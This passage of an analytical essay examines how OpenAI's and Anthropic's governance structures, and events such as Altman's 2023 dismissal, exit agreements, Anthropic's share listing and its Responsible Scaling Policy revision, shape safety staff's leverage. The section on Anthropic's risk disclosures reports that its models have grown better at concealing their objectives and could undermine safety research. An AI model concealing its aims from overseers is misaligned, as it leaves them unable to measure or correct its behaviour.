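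### The Charter and the capped profit

OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that its main duty was to humanity. It promised to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

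This is an unusual promise, as if Philip Morris had agreed to stop selling cigarettes once Liggett came close to a safe one. It is also very hard to invoke, because OpenAI kept for itself the decisions about whether a rival is close, has the right values and takes safety seriously. If a researcher argued that a competitor had met the conditions, her managers could reply that its odds of success were only 40%. They could also quote the Charter's statement that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective.

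By 2019 the founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computers. OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes with capped returns (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could make up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the non-profit. OpenAI later presented the cap, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as a way to avoid being tempted to release something catastrophically dangerous for unlimited profit. But a cap that high would not have affected investors' decisions until OpenAI was already a huge success.

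The rules about control were stricter. The non-profit's board ran the company, and only a minority of directors could hold stakes in it. Directors with stakes could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork.

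Victor DeNoble had no such agreement to show the managers who closed his laboratory. OpenAI's staff could quote the promise in the agreement, but the board held the power to dismiss the chief executive. An employee with a complaint had to persuade the directors, and the directors had to know what was happening in the company. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified in 2026 that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), that structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and McCauley came to doubt that they did.

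### The removal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said this was because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. Three of the four remaining directors were outsiders with no shares in OpenAI: McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. The fourth was Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist.

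Sutskever had supplied much of the evidence. In sworn testimony from October 2025, which a LessWrong user posted in part as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the outside directors asked for screenshots, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

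Up to this point the structure had worked roughly as its designers intended. A senior scientist took his concerns to directors who had no money at stake, an option nobody at Philip Morris or Exxon had, and the directors removed OpenAI's chief executive.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. McCauley testified that the directors heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire both men and anyone who followed them. On the Monday, staff sent the board a letter calling on all the directors to resign and warning that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By the end of that day, 747 of about 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in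 face of staff revolt* (2023). Some investors were also exploring legal action. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

In the terms of the worked example of leverage, the company stood to lose nearly everything, since without its researchers it would have had little left besides a contract for computers. Staff were also likely to act, because they would have lost little by leaving. They had Microsoft's offer, and Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, had promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Staff had more to lose if Altman did not return, because his dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

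Staff who wanted to delay a dangerous model would have had much less leverage. Microsoft would hardly have offered jobs to 700 people who wanted to go more slowly, and investors would have opposed them. The letter is very good evidence that OpenAI's employees could force a decision that investors also wanted, but much weaker evidence of what they could do without that support.

### Did the staff turn against the mission?

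The employees arguably used their leverage against the board, which was supposed to guard the mission. They had all signed a promise to put the Charter ahead of their shares, but the first time the board made a decision that threatened the value of those shares, nearly all of them demanded that its members resign.

The signatories disagreed and accused the board of undermining the mission. They complained that the directors had said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Sutskever recalled that executives had told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, and that Toner had replied that it would be consistent.

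Toner's remark was a disastrous thing to say to frightened employees, but it follows fairly directly from the Charter. In that document, OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed, and promised to stop competing in some circumstances. A mission that can never require a company to shrink or close does not constrain it much. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he was sure that this was not such a case.

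There is also a lot of evidence that the board acted badly. It gave employees a one-sentence explanation that was vague and included no examples. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had not spoken to several of the people his memo named as witnesses, and said "it didn't occur to me" to do so. The memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. When a lawyer asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the review, he didn't know.

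The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its powers, but had not made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

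That last finding is less reassuring than it seems, because WilmerHale also concluded that the board had been accurate when it said publicly that it could not trust what Altman told it. Directors who can't trust their chief executive have no good way of knowing whether the products are safe. When the review came out, Toner and McCauley said that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Altman denied in court in 2026 that he had tried to deceive the board.

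The signatures are also hard to interpret. Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, signed the letter, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. According to a news story reposted by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. This is the replacement argument applied to an entire company. Others presumably signed out of loyalty to Altman, for the sake of their shares, or because almost everyone they worked with already had.

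The staff were probably right that the board had handled the dismissal badly. But they also showed later directors that the board can't remove the chief executive without the consent of the employees and Microsoft, whatever the legal documents allow. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

OpenAI had promised in 2018 and 2019 that it would help or even merge with a rival that shared its values, and that weekend the directors also came close to doing so. They held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic about merging the two companies, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that Anthropic raised practical obstacles that soon ended the talks. Toner has called part of his account false. She said that she did not arrange the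 call and disagreed that the others wanted a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute. Asked why he had opposed the merger, Sutskever said, "I just didn't want to," and did not mention the Charter or the odds of anyone building AGI.

### The Superalignment team and its computers

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had made a promise that sounded much easier to check. It said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

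The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so a manager could keep the promise exactly while giving safety a small and shrinking part of the company's resources. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 400 a year later. The team's share would still be 20 units, only 5% of the new total. If the company spread those units evenly over the four years, the team would get 5 in the first year.

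By most accounts OpenAI did not do even that. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. The magazine relied on about half a dozen unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not publish figures that could have settled the question, but Leike publicly complained about the same problem.

Leike resigned that month, just after Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power. He thought the company should have spent much more effort on security, monitoring and safety for the next generations of models. Instead, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. Sutskever gave a milder reason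 for leaving, testifying that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team within days. Later in 2024 it closed Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI, especially the risk that a few companies would control most of the world's AI. Managers let the team's members look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell found none that would let her continue her work, and left. She testified that about half of her team also left.

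These losses hurt OpenAI's reputation, but there is little sign that the departing researchers got what they had asked for. The company created a safety and security committee of the board two weeks after Leike resigned. His resignation may have hastened this, though he had asked for computers and staff. Altman was one of the committee's first members, so he would have been helping to oversee his own decisions. He left in September, and the committee later gained real powers.

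### The exit agreements

Leike drew so much public attention partly because few others had spoken out. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares or similar stakes they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned.

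Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but he was still responsible for them. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

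Brown & Williamson had used similar methods against Jeffrey Wigand and fought him for years, whereas OpenAI backed down within days. OpenAI depended on recruiting people who cared about its mission, many of whom were friends of its former employees. This is some of the better evidence that a mission gives staff leverage, because the company gave up something useful without a court order.

Still, the agreements had kept former employees quiet until someone was willing to risk a fortune. In early 2024, their silence was almost no evidence that OpenAI was being careful, because the company had made it a condition of keeping their shares. Outsiders had no way of finding this out, and might have reasoned that if OpenAI had become reckless, the people who left would be saying so.

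The best-known count of departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on AGI safety and that about 16 were left. He described people giving up one by one rather than leaving in an organised protest. His count is an estimate by one critic who had already left, and it depends on whom he included as working on AGI safety. It also lacks a comparison with turnover among OpenAI's other researchers, whom every competitor was trying to hire. Something had probably gone wrong for OpenAI to lose nearly half the group, but the estimate doesn't show how many people left in protest and how many left for a better offer.

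### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. The non-profit would get shares in the corporation and spend the money from them on charity.

Former employees used the mission as a legal argument against the plan. Twelve of them submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. In April 2025, nine former employees joined more than twenty other experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They argued that the change would remove important safeguards and endanger the founding mission, according to Fortune. The attorneys general had authority because states supervise charities, and OpenAI's non-profit was registered in Delaware and based in California.

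In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, saying it had decided this after talking to the attorneys general and civic leaders. Both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The restructuring also removed the caps on profits.

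The foundation kept three important powers:

- It appoints all the directors of the company and can remove them at any time.
- Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh it against shareholders' returns.

The last of these is stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the two. It is also more durable than the promise of computing power to Leike's team, because OpenAI made these commitments to state officials who can take it to court.

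Almost all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) noted. This overlap weakens the foundation's powers over the company. If the foundation wanted to remove the company's directors for neglecting safety, its own directors would mostly be removing themselves. The attorneys general required some separation. For example, the chairman of the safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company. But the 2023 board was more independent than this, and staff and investors still overturned its decision to dismiss Sam Altman in five days.

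It is hard to say how much credit the former employees deserve, because Musk's lawsuit, other charities and the attorneys general's own lawyers all added pressure for the same outcome. But the nine who signed the letter had inside knowledge of the company and could cite written promises OpenAI had made to them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's case was the most ambitious attempt to make a court enforce the mission. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He argued that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had turned a charity into a business that enriched its insiders. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to hand up to $150 billion to the foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026). Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

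Musk was an awkward defender of OpenAI's mission because he owned a competing AI company. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Campbell testified for Musk, but said that the approach to safety at Musk's AI company was probably worse than OpenAI's.

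The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026, and the mission came up repeatedly. OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that AI required enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft paid for. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that the non-profit had given up a lot of value in 2023 and 2025 without properly checking what it got in return. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts.

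OpenAI's lawyers had a good answer about money. The foundation's stake was by then worth about $200 billion, and they asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission OpenAI couldn't afford to pursue. He said the foundation could have had more. Neither answer addresses Leike and Campbell's complaint, which was about how the company chose to use its resources.

On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) pointed out that the jurors had answered questions about the deadline and did not rule on the accusations. Musk announced he would appeal.

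No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission. But the lawsuit put Sutskever's memo and the directors' testimony on the public record within three years of the events, while the tobacco industry's files took decades to come out.

### Who could enforce a written mission

OpenAI can edit its own mission. Its original announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), expressed the hope that people would share AI as widely "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "as possible". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission descriptions in OpenAI's annual tax filings and shows that the 2024 filing cut the description to a single sentence that doesn't mention safety. It would be a mistake to read too much into the loss of "safely", particularly as OpenAI's Charter still has a whole section on safety.

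The promise to stop competing is a more serious case. In April 2026 Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles to guide the company's work but did not include the promise. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to "collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so an employee can still quote it. But when OpenAI (2026) published its policy agenda that June, it named the five new principles as its guide. Altman had promised to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain this omission.

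No employee could have stopped him. Staff had signed agreements to put the Charter first, but they had no obvious way to make the company keep its side. Under American law, generally only attorneys general and a charity's own directors can enforce the charity's purpose. Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue if its directors ignore the stated purpose, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares, with a lower threshold for companies listed on a stock exchange. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, 2% of OpenAI was worth $10 billion. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, so even he would have needed other shareholders to join him in suing.

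OpenAI's written mission gave its staff advantages that DeNoble and Wigand never had. Sutskever could take his memo to directors whose stated duty was to humanity, while Wigand could only write to a chief executive whose duty was to sell cigarettes. The former employees who wrote to the attorneys general could argue that OpenAI was breaking its own rules, which is much easier to argue to an official than that it was behaving immorally. But staff needed someone with legal power to act on these arguments. The old board acted, and three of its four directors lost their seats after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The attorneys general acted in 2025, and employees could not use the same threat against them.

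## Anthropic from breakaway lab to stock market filing

Dario Amodei and six colleagues saw OpenAI's mission compete with its business while they worked there, and they left after losing arguments about how it should develop and sell AI. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which was meant to handle the same pressures better. If safety staff have leverage at any frontier AI company, they should have it at Anthropic. The company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

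### Why a worried company builds AI

Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that somebody will soon build very powerful AI whatever it does, so it is better for careful people to be among the builders. They need the most capable models to study how such models go wrong, and they need customers to pay for the computers. Anthropic also argues that governments will listen to a company with leading products, and that such a company can set an example rivals feel they have to match, which it calls a "race to the top".

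Some evidence suggests that rivals do follow. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, though both may already have been working towards one. But companies can copy each other's exceptions too. In 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without comparable safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI adopted much the same exception.

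The safety commitments also brought in money and people. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had spent years funding research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first investment round. Jan Leike left OpenAI complaining about its safety culture and soon joined Anthropic.

Anthropic's existence probably gave OpenAI's safety staff more leverage, because they could threaten to leave for a competitor that did similar work. Anthropic's reputation for safety makes it harder for its own staff to leave on principle. A researcher who thinks it is the most careful of the frontier companies can't threaten to join a more careful one, so she has to choose between staying and giving up work on the newest models.

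### Did the founders speed up the race?

Some critics inside the AI safety movement call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". These critics think the founders did more to start the AI race than they have since done to make it safe.

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand specialised chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps. Amodei argued that OpenAI should make its models bigger as fast as possible but delay their release to allow time to make them safe.

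His interest in model size came partly from safety research. His team was developing a way to train models on human judgements of their behaviour, and he needed a language model good enough to hold a real conversation about values. The technique worked and also made the models much easier to sell.

In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders co-wrote a paper on scaling laws. It showed how predictably language models improve with more data, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The critics say the paper showed every competitor what to do next. They also reject the defence that someone else would have done it anyway. Google had invented the design behind these models, but its executives did not invest heavily in very large ones until ChatGPT frightened them in late 2022.

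The timing is also awkward for the critics. Google's executives did not act until OpenAI released ChatGPT, more than two years after GPT-3 became available and after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Before that, they had turned down one of their own research leaders who wanted to build something similar. Still, OpenAI built ChatGPT on the founders' work. The critics guess that OpenAI brought such a product forward by at least a few years. Nobody can check that, but it is hard to believe the founders made no difference.

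Anthropic's best answer is that it once delayed a release. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, partly because it feared that releasing it would set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

Anthropic may have given up the chance to be the company everyone had heard of. That would be a lot to sacrifice for appearances, so the episode supports the claim that the founders meant what they said. But it delayed the start of the race by only a few months, which supports their later claim that one company achieves little by stopping alone.

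### Who controls the company

American companies must file an S-1 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, calls the company's governance "novel". Anthropic has five classes of shares, whose holders have very different powers.

| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% on general matters |
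| F | The seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes most directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, but their special share gives them a majority of the general vote however many shares the company issues. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. A serious quarrel would therefore leave the decision to investors, so the founders have a strong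 reason to settle their differences first. The special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful soon. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty when Anthropic filed. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows AI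 risk, calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Suppose a researcher is convinced that the next model is too dangerous to release, and her managers disagree. She could go to the trustees, but Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise and can replace the directors they appoint, but the new directors would then have to overrule or dismiss Amodei. She could also approach the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

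Shortly before the listing, directors appointed by the Trust did not hold a majority on the board. A LessWrong user, loops (2026), noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* in early October that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant. Its three appointees could only tie if the other three directors voted together, and Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote. The Trust could gain a majority by filling the seat.

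It is also unclear whether anyone at Anthropic has to ask the board before releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he has seen no explicit rule requiring this in the prospectus. By contrast, the safety committee at OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders left, has explicit authority to stop a release because state attorneys general insisted on it. OpenAI's staff therefore have a clearer rule to appeal to on this point than Anthropic's staff do.

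### How founders and employees can overrule the Trust

The agreement that governs the Trust was still secret in October 2026. A *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the Trust could also block some major decisions, under terms the company had not disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement before the listing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as now allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

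In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and chief executive had no legal right to overturn the board's decision, but they did so by threatening to leave. Anthropic's rules would give its founders and staff a lawful way to do something similar. That could protect the company from trustees who panic or know too little about AI, but it also means that the Trust can't resist a chief executive for long if the staff strongly support them.

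If the founders need employees' votes to overrule the Trust, ordinary safety staff gain some influence, because employees can refuse and keep the Trust in place. But safety staff vote as part of the whole workforce, most of whom don't work on safety, and they can use their votes only to defend the Trust's power, not to delay a model.

The stock market listing also made it easier for employees to sue, though probably nobody intended this. Shareholders who want to sue over a neglected public purpose need 2% of the shares at a private company such as OpenAI, but at a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Two Anthropic employees with $1 million each could therefore bring a case, which even Ilya Sutskever could not have done alone at OpenAI. They would probably lose, because Delaware courts give directors wide discretion in balancing profit and purpose, and a judge would be reluctant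 to rule on whether a model was safe. But a lawsuit might let them force the company to hand over documents, a power that scientists at the cigarette companies lacked.

### What Anthropic tells investors about extinction

Anthropic warns in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says that people within the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks of all kinds. The company says that AI systems might act harmfully "at scale without human intervention". Its models already do much of its research, including safety research, and a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave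 as intended.

Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures from any company about to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing the danger down, because it mentioned extinction only briefly, in the passive voice, and treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. Nolan was comparing the disclosures with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with the size of the danger. A software company would never write such things, but Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and "could pose" is a mild way to describe odds like those.

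The warnings are weak evidence of candour because companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue over any they leave out. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a reason to put more in writing, at least while drafting this document, whereas a cigarette company's lawyers wanted scientists to write less down because smokers could use it in court.

By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will deliberately limit how fast its AI capabilities advance (the industry calls this "pacing the frontier") only if the whole industry does the same. He says the core of its business plan is getting AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An employee who wants the company to slow down even if its rivals don't is asking it to depart from what it has just told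 its new shareholders.

Anthropic also argues that safety attracts business customers, who want AI they can trust. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million in the year to the end of September 2026. But that figure doesn't show how many of them came for safety and how many came because Claude writes good code. If safety does sell, Anthropic already has a commercial reason to provide the kinds that customers notice, such as a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak data. Staff would then need leverage mainly to secure precautions against disasters that no customer would pay extra to prevent.

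### What the listing did to employees and critics

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares closed their first day at just over $97. Employees could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026).

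A hypothetical employee with 50,000 shares could have sold 5,000 of them for about $485,000, enough to live on for years if she resigned in protest. But her remaining shares would be worth about $4.4 million, and a scandal that cut the price by 10% would cost her about $436,000. As at Juul, the money makes it easier to give up a salary but more expensive to speak out. Unlike Juul's staff, she could also see the value of her shares change every day.

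The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares were worth about $130 billion at the first day's closing price. The pledge weakens the suspicion that the founders talk about safety to get rich, although each would keep about $4.7 billion at that price. Anthropic has put another 5% of the company, worth about $82 billion, into a fund for charity and other work that supports its mission.

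If even a small part of this money goes to groups that study AI risk, some of Anthropic's most likely critics will depend on grants that grow with its share price. Abdalla and Abdalla's worry about company money in universities would apply to these grants too. The donors could reduce the problem by letting independent people choose the recipients, but the groups would still know where the money came from.

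### The refusal to the Pentagon

In one week of February 2026, Anthropic faced two decisions that tested its commitments, including whether to give the American military unrestricted use of Claude.

Anthropic was willing to do some military work. It had signed a military contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and Claude was already running on classified networks. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current AI is too unreliable to control such weapons, which left open the possibility of agreeing later.

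President Trump announced that he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might endanger national security. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and was still waiting for an answer when it filed its S-1.

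Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Its revenue in the first three months of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, so even the full $200 million would have been about 4% of one quarter's sales. The indirect costs were potentially far larger, because companies that sell to the military might have to avoid Claude too. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" even if it won in court, and could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. But Claude also rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend, as people downloaded it in support.

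This dispute is the best evidence in Anthropic's history that it will accept losses to uphold a principle. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have accepted the department's wording and announced a new ethics committee. The dispute was also public, so outsiders could follow it as it happened instead of waiting decades for court documents.

The refusal is weaker evidence that safety staff have leverage. Amodei made the decision, and he may have agreed with them. He must also have known that many employees would be furious if he gave in, and some might have left. Either consideration would have led to the same outcome, so the outcome can't show which mattered more. The refusal also didn't deprive the military of AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, saying that it included similar limits.

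### The promise to pause

The other decision changed the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in 2023. The original policy sorted models into levels of danger and set safety standards for each. Anthropic also promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with a much more conditional one.

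| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would hold back | When it could not meet the safety standard for a model's level of danger | Mainly when it had a significant lead and could not make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe |
| If competitors carried on regardless | It would still hold back, except in an extreme emergency | It could resume once it no longer had a significant lead |

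Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for, it added, and a single company could not realistically meet the strictest security standards without government help. It promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for reducing them.

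Some of this is persuasive. A promise that Anthropic would have broken under pressure was not worth much, and an honest statement of what it would do is more useful to legislators. Outsiders may also learn more from the reports than they did from the old danger levels.

But the company could have foreseen most of these problems in 2023, when it already had competitors and knew that security was hard. The retreat was also gradual, and tended to come as the rules began to constrain the company. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its stricter security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated theft by its own staff. About a week later it released the first model covered by that standard.

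The new condition has a more basic flaw. Suppose two companies each promise to pause only if they are well ahead. When they are level, neither has to stop, even if both think the next model is dangerous and would happily stop together. The promise therefore applies least when the race is closest, which is when people are most likely to cut corners. Anthropic responds that an industry-wide agreement would solve this, and it would. Until there is one, each company decides whether the promise applies by judging for itself how far ahead it is.

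Safety staff lost a useful argument as a result. Under the old policy, a researcher could tell her manager that a safeguard was not ready and that the company had promised to wait. Now the manager can reply that a competitor is only two months behind. Some safety staff may have agreed with the change for the reasons Anthropic gave, so it doesn't prove that managers overruled them. It does show that the board could reverse the promise after consulting the Trust, without permission from a court, a regulator or the researchers who had joined because of it.

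The two decisions are more consistent than they first appear. Anthropic accepted losses to keep limits on how one customer could use Claude, but gave up a limit that might have forced it to stop building more powerful versions. Limits on use drive away some customers, but Anthropic could lose its place at the frontier if it had to stop development, and the founders' whole argument depends on keeping that place.

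Stopping has also become much more expensive. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computers and the buildings and power they need. Spread evenly over twenty years, that is about $11 billion a quarter, whether or not the company has a new model to sell. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo describes this as a threshold that triggers extra safety rules. Such acceleration is also roughly Anthropic's goal, if Mowshowitz has read the business plan correctly.

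## California's AI safety bills and company staff

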